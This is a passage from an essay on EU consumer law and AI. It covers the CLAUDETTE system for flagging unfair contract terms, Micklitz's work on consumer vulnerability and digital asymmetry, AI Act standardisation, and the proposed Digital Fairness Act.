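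The simplest method represents a sentence by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, giving more weight to rare ones. A support vector machine (SVM) then learns a boundary between positive and negative examples. The team trained one SVM for all unfair clauses, and also a set of eight, one for each type of clause, which flags a sentence if any of the eight does. Tree kernels compare the grammatical structure of sentences. Another method, SVM-HMM, labels the sentences of a contract as a sequence, because an unfair clause often runs over several sentences. The team also tried two kinds of neural network, which learn their own representation of the words. An ensemble combined five of the systems and flagged a sentence if at least three agreed.

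Each contract in turn served as the test, while the systems learned from the other 49. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that the lawyers had also marked, and recall is the share of marked sentences that the system flagged. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). These are the averages over the 50 contracts:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single SVM | 0.729 | 0.830 | 0.769 |
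| Eight SVMs | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.784 |
| Tree kernels | 0.777 | 0.718 | 0.739 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.729 | 0.739 | 0.722 |
| Long short-term memory network | 0.696 | 0.723 | 0.698 |
| Single SVM-HMM | 0.759 | 0.778 | 0.758 |
| Eight SVM-HMMs | 0.848 | 0.720 | 0.772 |
| Ensemble | 0.828 | 0.798 | 0.806 |
| Flagging every sentence | 0.123 | 1.000 | 0.217 |

The ensemble did best, but the team put the eight SVMs on its public website because they were much more efficient. An average contract in the collection has about 21 marked sentences. At these rates the website would find roughly 16 of them, miss four or five, and wrongly flag about four others. That is good enough to show a lawyer where to start, but a consumer could not assume that a contract with no flags is safe.

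The neural networks ranked last, which the team thought might be because there was too little text to train them. Single words and short phrases carried most of the information. The most informative word pairs included "any time", "sole discretion" and "reserves the". Drafters of online terms evidently use much the same language whatever the service.

### One clause from the legal test to the flag

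Academia.edu, a site for sharing academic papers, reserved the right to end its services and terms "at any time and without prior notice". The site wrote this clause alone, so it meets the first condition of Article 3. For the second, a lawyer would argue that users can lose the profile and collection of papers they have built up overnight, while the company does not have to give a reason. The CLAUDETTE lawyers gave the clause a 3. They gave a 2 to Dropbox's termination clause, which listed grounds, such as a breach of the terms, and promised notice.

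The system turns the Academia.edu sentence into words and word pairs, several of which are typical of unfair clauses. If the SVM for termination clauses classifies the sentence as positive, the website prints it in bold and names the type of clause. The Dropbox clause would get the same flag, since the output doesn't distinguish between ratings of 2 and 3.

The flag therefore shows that a sentence resembles sentences the lawyers marked, not that a court would strike the clause down. The scores do not measure how courts would rule either, because the team tested the system against its own lawyers' labels, some of which are predictions about questions no court had decided. A court would also look at the circumstances. Lippi and colleagues accepted that a right to terminate might be fair if both sides have it, and unfair if the consumer would lose purchased apps or an email address.

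How a clause affects a customer can depend even on the next paragraph. Dropbox's terms sent disputes to courts in San Francisco, which was scored 3, and then exempted customers whose own law lets them sue at home, which was scored 1. A system that judges one sentence at a time will flag the first clause for a European customer whom it does not affect.

### Giving reasons

Flagging a clause as unfair without giving a reason is of little help to a lawyer. In *Memory networks for consumer protection* (2020), Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues tried to supply the reason as well. Micklitz was not an author, but three members of the CLAUDETTE team were. Ruggeri and colleagues doubled the collection to 100 contracts, with 21,063 sentences, and kept only the five types of clause that had been hardest to detect or could be unfair for several different reasons.

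Legal experts wrote the possible reasons in plain English sentences. The researchers stored these in the memory of a neural network, which learned to use them when classifying a clause. For the Academia.edu clause, a suitable reason would be that the contract allows termination without stating any grounds. The new system matched or beat the older methods on all five types. It was better at picking the relevant reasons when the training data linked them to each clause.

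This makes the output easier to check, because a lawyer can look for grounds for termination elsewhere in the contract. But the reasons come from a list drawn up in advance, so an unusual clause may get a reason that does not fit.

### Consumers' own AI

The team also made a political argument in a short comment, *Consumer Protection Requires Artificial Intelligence* (Lippi, Contissa and colleagues, 2019). They started from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's idea that the best defence against economic power is an opposing power. Companies now use AI to profile customers and influence what they buy. Micklitz and his co-authors concluded that new laws were necessary but not enough, and that consumers and their organisations needed AI of their own. Besides software to read contracts, they imagined tools that would detect discriminatory prices, report data leaks and collect evidence for class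 actions. They did not expect the market to supply such tools, even if the law allowed punitive damages, and asked governments and foundations to provide the initial funding.

*The Force Awakens* extends the argument to rights that consumers have but never find. The meditation app Headspace, for example, let users opt out of compulsory arbitration if they wrote within 30 days, but the offer was deep in its terms. The authors also considered advertising aimed at people in a weak moment, which Micklitz later took up as "digital vulnerability". They insisted that the tools should help people enforce the law, not become an alternative to it.

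This puts the access justice of the Florence years into practice. The weak point is enforcement. Loos and Luzak, and Micklitz himself, had already found unfair terms all over the internet by reading them, yet the companies went on using them. A faster search helps an organisation that has the money and legal powers to act on the results. The advisory council's digital agency would have supplied some of those powers, so the two proposals complement each other.

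The legal test for unfair terms may be another obstacle to automated detection. In *Digitized Terms*, Möslein argues that lawmakers designed fairness review for contracts between two parties, and that it seems inadequate for platform terms backed by data analysis and technology that enforces them automatically. If he is right, even a detector that made no errors would be applying the wrong criteria to these terms.

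After retiring, Micklitz joined the research team of Giovanni Sartor, who had co-written the CLAUDETTE paper, the comment and *The Force Awakens*. The team's ERC project dealt with the regulation of "computations", which, according to the University of Rijeka's profile of Micklitz, means processes and systems. This subject is wider than contracts and closer to the algorithm act the advisory council had wanted.

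### Language models take over

CLAUDETTE's classifiers are now outdated, but researchers still use its labelled contracts. *Text to Trust* (2025) compares three ways of using language models on them. Full fine-tuning, which retrains a whole model on the labelled clauses, gave the best overall results with BERT and DistilBERT, two fairly small models. Adjusting only a small set of added weights in models such as LLaMA took less computing power and was still accurate. Prompting GPT-4o and o3-mini without any examples was quick to set up and caught a high share of the unfair clauses. Prompting would suit an organisation with no labelled data, provided someone checks the flagged clauses. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap between prompting and fine-tuning.

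An Italian experiment had pointed to the same conclusion. In *Annotation and Classification of Relevant Clauses in Terms-and-Conditions Contracts*, Bizzaro, Della Valentina and colleagues (2024) sorted clauses by type, without judging whether they were unfair. Their fine-tuned models reached accuracies between 0.79 and 0.95, while a prompted model did little better than chance on most types. The prompted model was small by today's standards, and the researchers had picked its examples at random. The two lawyers who labelled the contracts agreed almost perfectly (0.92 on a scale where 1 is full agreement), but identifying what a clause is about is much easier than judging whether it is fair.

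Researchers have since turned to larger collections and other kinds of terms. *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them* (2025) covers unfavourable financial terms on shopping websites. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) applies language models to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to give reasons when they remove content. It connects the official categories for those reasons with the platforms' own terms, and cites CLAUDETTE as similar work. It also describes an earlier study in which Eßer and Spanakis matched TikTok's stated reasons to its terms and labelled 100 of them. Both the reasons and the terms were often so broad that they could cover almost anything.

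## Vulnerable consumers, technical standards and constitutional limits on AI

CLAUDETTE works on text, but much of what a company does to its customers online never appears in the terms of service, such as how it orders offers, when it sends messages and how many clicks it requires to cancel. Whether these practices are unfair depends partly on what the law may expect of consumers, a question Micklitz had been writing about for years before he turned to apps.

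### Three types of consumer

At a conference in Porto Alegre in 2017, Micklitz presented a "tri-partite" picture of the consumer as vulnerable, confident or responsible. Vulnerable consumers have trouble coping with a market, for example because they are ill or deep in debt. Confident consumers trust products and contracts without checking them closely. Responsible consumers inform themselves and consider the wider effects of what they buy. Micklitz linked each type to its own legal rules and procedures. For example, more product information may help responsible consumers, but it doesn't help people who cannot pay their electricity bills.

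The types had already appeared in the opinion he wrote for the 2012 German Jurists' Conference (Deutscher Juristentag), where lawyers debate and vote on reform proposals. In it he asked whether consumers and businesses needed a new architecture of consumer law. If consumers differ this much, rules written for one well-informed buyer suit only some of them.

Reifner disagreed "loudly and firmly" in Porto Alegre. Micklitz remembered him saying that dividing consumers into categories weakened their status, and that the law should see them as a class, like the working class. In his own comment on the tribute, however, Reifner wrote that consumers do not form a class, because everybody can be a consumer. He opposed sorting people at all, called vulnerable consumers an invented group, and wanted to define consumers by the purpose of their transactions. Either version of the objection also has a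 practical basis, because a rule that protects everybody has more supporters than a rule for the weak, and nobody has to prove membership of a group to use it.

### From vulnerable groups to everyone

Four years later, *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (Helberger, Lynskey et al., 2021) described vulnerability as a condition that all online consumers share. BEUC had commissioned the study from six researchers. Micklitz wrote the part on vulnerability with the Amsterdam lawyer Natali Helberger, the ethicist Marijn Sax and the communication scientist Joanna Strycharz.

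They wanted to rethink the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the EU's general law on advertising and selling to consumers. Courts normally judge a practice from the viewpoint of the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Article 5(3) makes an exception for practices that affect only a clearly identifiable group whose members are vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could have foreseen this. The exception only changes the viewpoint from which the court judges, so targeting adults in such a group is not unfair in itself.

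The four authors thought it was a mistake to list only causes that lie within the person. They adopted the legal theorist Martha Fineman's idea that nobody can avoid vulnerability. They also used a philosophical distinction between dispositional (potential) vulnerability and occurrent (materialised) vulnerability. A customer is dispositionally vulnerable if a company holds a profile of what persuades them, even if the company has never used it. Their journal article *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* describes digital vulnerability as "architectural, relational, and data-driven".

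The argument of the BEUC study runs as follows:

1. Companies collect data on how people behave in an app or online shop, test several versions of it at once, and can change it at any time for everyone or for a single user.
2. With these tools they can discover what makes a particular person give in, and can create the conditions for it. The longer someone uses the service, the more the company learns and the harder it may be to leave.
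3. All users face such systems, so all are at least dispositionally vulnerable, although their ability to cope varies.
4. Users cannot understand the system, however much the company tells them about it. Rules against misleading information therefore miss the problem.
5. Courts should treat the system itself as an aggressive practice under Articles 8 and 9 of the directive, which cover undue influence from a position of power. As a last resort, they can use the general duty of professional diligence in Article 5.
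6. The company should then have to show that it does not collect and process data in an aggressive or unfair way.

The study is convincing about what companies can do, since even small app developers can buy the necessary testing tools ready-made, but less so about how often they succeed. Helberger and colleagues wrote that vulnerabilities "are the product of digital consumer markets", a broader claim than their examples support. They accepted, for instance, that health apps such as Headspace and Strava can help people, even though the companies profit from keeping users.

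### A new name and a shifted burden

The legal chapter replaced "digital vulnerability" with "digital asymmetry", on the grounds that EU energy and telecoms law already uses "vulnerable consumers" in a narrower sense and that no consumer likes to be called weak. The new term describes how companies use technology rather than the customer, which also answers much of Reifner's complaint. Micklitz probably drafted this chapter, because his initials mark the emphasis in one quotation and he has since made the same argument under his name alone. He also restated it with two of the co-authors, Helberger and Rott, in *The Regulatory Gap* (2021), which added a discussion of the EU's new digital laws.

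The chapter includes a warning from German case law. In 1993 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on cases of people who had guaranteed their relatives' debts, and told civil courts to correct unusually burdensome contracts that resulted from "structurally unequal negotiating power". The ruling ended the worst guarantees, but courts never applied the idea in their routine review of standard terms. Courts and lawmakers came to treat the consumer's problem as a lack of information, and the concept of digital asymmetry could be narrowed in the same way.

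Changing the burden of proof would give the phrase legal effect. A company with the burden of argumentation has to explain and justify its system, while one with the burden of proof also loses if the court remains unsure. Helberger and colleagues wrote that their approach justified shifting the burden of argumentation, "if not the burden of proof". They went further in a later passage, quoted in the consumer-law blog post *New study on consumer protection in the digital age* (2021), where they wrote that the unfairness of "data exploitation strategies", their term for the business plan behind data collection, "is presumed".

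They drew a parallel with unfair contract terms, where a business that claims to have negotiated a standard term has to prove it. The parallel is incomplete, because the business does not have to prove that the term is fair. A better reason for shifting the burden of proof is that outsiders cannot see how a company's system chooses its offers. *Escher's Relativity* (Helberger, Micklitz and Twigg-Flesner, 2025) summarises a narrower proposal that Peter Rott based on this point in 2025. A claimant would present some basic facts, such as simultaneous screenshots showing different prices, and the court would then presume unfairness unless the trader disproved it. Rott would also lower the standard of proof in complex digital cases to "more likely than not" and make traders keep records. His version is easier to defend than a general presumption, because a company would have to answer only after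 someone had found signs of a problem. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) contains a similar demand.

Rott and Micklitz also co-wrote the 2024 sequel, *Digital fairness for consumers*, with six others. It criticises EU legislators for assuming that existing consumer law was sufficient, while the new digital laws dealt with consumers only occasionally and erratically. One chapter, which Micklitz did not write, proposes a "right to constructive optimisation", which would entitle people to have large platforms respect their interests when deciding what a recommendation system should optimise.

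### An app that waits for a bad night

Suppose a meditation app records how its users sleep, and its operator has learned from tests that people are most likely to buy a yearly subscription after several bad nights. At two in the morning, a healthy 35-year-old who cannot sleep receives an offer of half price for the next ten minutes. The price and the deadline are genuine. Helberger, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Reyna (2017) had already raised concerns about such timing in *The Perfect Match?*, giving the example of companies calculating that the morning is the best time to advertise beauty products.

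Under the average-consumer test, the offer is probably lawful, because a circumspect person would read the price, notice the deadline and decline. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair people's decisions, but it kept the test. A claimant would still have to show that the offer was likely to distort an average consumer's choice.

This user does not belong to any of the listed groups either. She is not ill, old or especially gullible, and her poor sleep may be temporary. If the operator had targeted people with diagnosed insomnia, a court could judge the offer from their viewpoint, but it would still have to find the offer misleading or aggressive. Article 9 also mentions traders who knowingly exploit a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement, but a few bad nights hardly qualify.

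A court that starts from digital vulnerability would examine the whole system, including the sleep data, the tests and the reason for sending the offer at two in the morning. If the burden shifts, the operator has to explain these, which helps a user who has seen only one message. But the concept does not decide the case. If the operator had sent her a free breathing exercise at the same hour, or had sent the discount to all users at noon, she would have been just as vulnerable by definition, and few people would call either message unfair. The court still needs a rule about which uses of knowledge about users are wrong, for example a ban on timing sales by signs of distress.

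### "If everyone is vulnerable, then no one is"

Critics had raised this problem before the BEUC study. Reich wanted to keep vulnerability separate from the general weakness of consumers so that the concept would not become too broad. The political theorist Alyson Cole argued that a universal concept obscures the needs of specific groups. Helberger and colleagues discussed both objections and replied that all users face the same kind of system but differ in their resources and ability to react.

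In *Digital Vulnerability for All*, Infantino and Crea (2025) answer the objection with two presumptions. Courts would presume that everyone is vulnerable online, but the other side could show that a particular person, such as a skilled computer scientist, was not. Courts would also presume additional vulnerability for people in groups at risk of discrimination. Infantino and Crea think this preserves legal certainty, because nobody would need to examine each person's weaknesses. They answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that all consumer law is paternalistic to some extent.

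These presumptions would keep the needs of particular groups from being overlooked, but they would not help with the sleepless user, because a court that presumes her vulnerable still does not know whether the offer was wrong. The objection is therefore right about the label "vulnerable". It has less force against the shifted burden of proof, since a rule about who must explain a hidden system can be useful even if it applies to every customer.

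### Who writes the standards for AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These duties cover areas such as data quality and human oversight, mostly in general terms, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. European standards bodies write the standards at the Commission's request. If a provider follows them, its system is presumed to comply with the law.

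The EU has used this method for product safety since the 1980s. Micklitz knew it from his years in Bremen, where he wrote his habilitation thesis on how citizens could take part in making safety rules. In 2023 he examined its use in digital law for BEUC and ANEC, the organisation that represents consumers in European standardisation. He objected mainly to extending the method from technical safety to fundamental rights. Engineers can decide how much weight a ladder must bear, but how much unequal treatment a credit-scoring system may produce is a political and legal question that a private committee has no mandate to settle. Companies can also pay staff to sit on such committees for years, which few consumer groups can afford.

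In the 2025 editorial, Micklitz, Helberger and Christian Twigg-Flesner listed standards bodies among the causes of a "privatization of consumer law". They also criticised the reliance on self-certification, under which companies are the first to judge their own compliance.

There is a reasonable case for the method, since parliaments cannot write test procedures and standards are voluntary. A provider may prove compliance in another way, but that costs money and carries legal risk, so most providers have good reason to follow the standard. The Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott* (2016), and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing standards on toy safety. Access to the text is useful to consumers, but it gives them no say in what the committees write.

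The standards bodies also missed the April 2025 deadline for the AI standards, which the Commission had requested in 2023. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Micklitz's ERC team had found that European standards played a small part in services, but the timetable of the AI Act, a law on fundamental rights, had come to depend on them.

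### Private power and the limits of EU law

*Constitutional Challenges in the Algorithmic Society* (2021), a collection that Micklitz edited with Giovanni Sartor and four others, also raises the worry about private rule-making. Constitutions mainly limit governments, but companies now run many of the systems that sort people and their speech. Micklitz and Aurélie Anne Villanueva contributed a chapter on the responsibilities of companies, but other scholars wrote most of the chapters, so the book's proposals are not all his.

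Helberger and colleagues described this private power concretely in the 2025 editorial, for which Helberger wrote the first draft. Under the Digital Services Act, a large platform writes terms of use, enforces them and hears complaints about them. Meta has created a court-like Oversight Board. One company therefore holds powers that a constitution would divide, and the act does not require the company to separate them. Consumers have hardly any direct rights against platforms under the new laws and mostly have to complain to an authority.

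Constitutional law also limits what the EU can do about this. In the legal chapter of the 2021 study, Micklitz and his co-authors pointed out that the EU has only the powers its treaties give it. The 2005 directive, adopted to build the internal market, protects consumers' economic interests, but data-driven systems also affect people as citizens, for instance through political advertising.

The chapter considered two ways around the problem. Article 114(5) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU allows a member state to introduce stricter rules based on new scientific evidence, but only for a problem specific to that state, and digitisation affects all of them. Article 169 is somewhat wider in scope but would limit the EU to minimum rules. The chapter concluded that EU law did not cover the effects of the digital economy on society, and that extending it would need political action as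 well as court rulings. So even a successful theory of digital asymmetry would leave much of AI's influence outside consumer law.

### The Digital Fairness Act

Micklitz was pessimistic about consumer law in 2025. In an article summarised in the editorial, he argued that consumer law had risen with the project of building the internal market and was therefore exposed to political change. According to the editorial, the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan contains the word "innovation" 62 times and "consumer" once.

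On 11 November 2026 the European Commission nevertheless proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a large consumer law that would repeal the 2005 directive and move its content into a regulation, which applies directly in all member states. It would also add nearly twenty new obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the member states' ministers have yet to take positions.

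Part of the proposal is close to the BEUC studies. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome Article 5(3), under which personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable even if they don't belong to a group defined by a characteristic such as age or disability. Article 10 bans deceptive or manipulative interfaces, and the Commission could add to the list of banned practices.

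But the proposal still distinguishes in places between average and vulnerable consumers, according to Ströbele Romero's *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (2026). BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) had asked for a definition of the average consumer that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online. Two days before publication, the Danish MEP Christel Schaldemose similarly said that most people can be deceived online.

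This omission matters in the case of the meditation app. Under the proposal, companies could not use sensitive data to personalise advertising, even for adults. If sleep records count as health data, the operator could not use them to time its offer. The sleepless user might also count as vulnerable because of her circumstances that night. A specific ban could protect her without a theory of universal vulnerability, though it would not cover an operator that inferred her state from harmless-looking data.

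The proposal differs most from the 2021 study in how it treats addictive design. Users would be able to switch off features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, but companies could leave them on by default. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen defended this by saying that many adults like some of these features, such as the daily "streaks" in language and exercise apps. Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak expects a new version of the cookie banner. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, also thinks the proposal leaves too much work to users. She welcomes much of the rest, however, and cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year.

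Virkkunen has a point about streaks, but a switch is a weak safeguard when the company also designs it. Helberger and colleagues cited internal Google documents from a US lawsuit, which showed that even employees who helped design the privacy settings often did not understand them.

Before the change from directive to regulation, Micklitz (2022) predicted in *The Full Harmonization Dream* that the untidy results of uniform EU rules would lead to calls for regulations. He regretted that member states had no room to experiment, and thought that a new legal form would not remove the overlap between EU and national law. The Commission argues that a regulation would replace 27 national versions and is a legal precondition for enforcing consumer law centrally in some cases. Central enforcement would at least address the weakness that let unfair terms persist online.

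In its statement of reasons for the proposal, the Commission refers to its 2024 review of consumer law, instructions from its president, and resolutions of Parliament and the Council. It cites neither Micklitz nor the BEUC studies there, so the similarities are no evidence that he influenced the text. BEUC did put related arguments to the Commission in *Towards European Digital Fairness* (2023), a response to the consultation for the 2024 review, which claims that companies influence decisions in ways too complex for the average consumer to understand.
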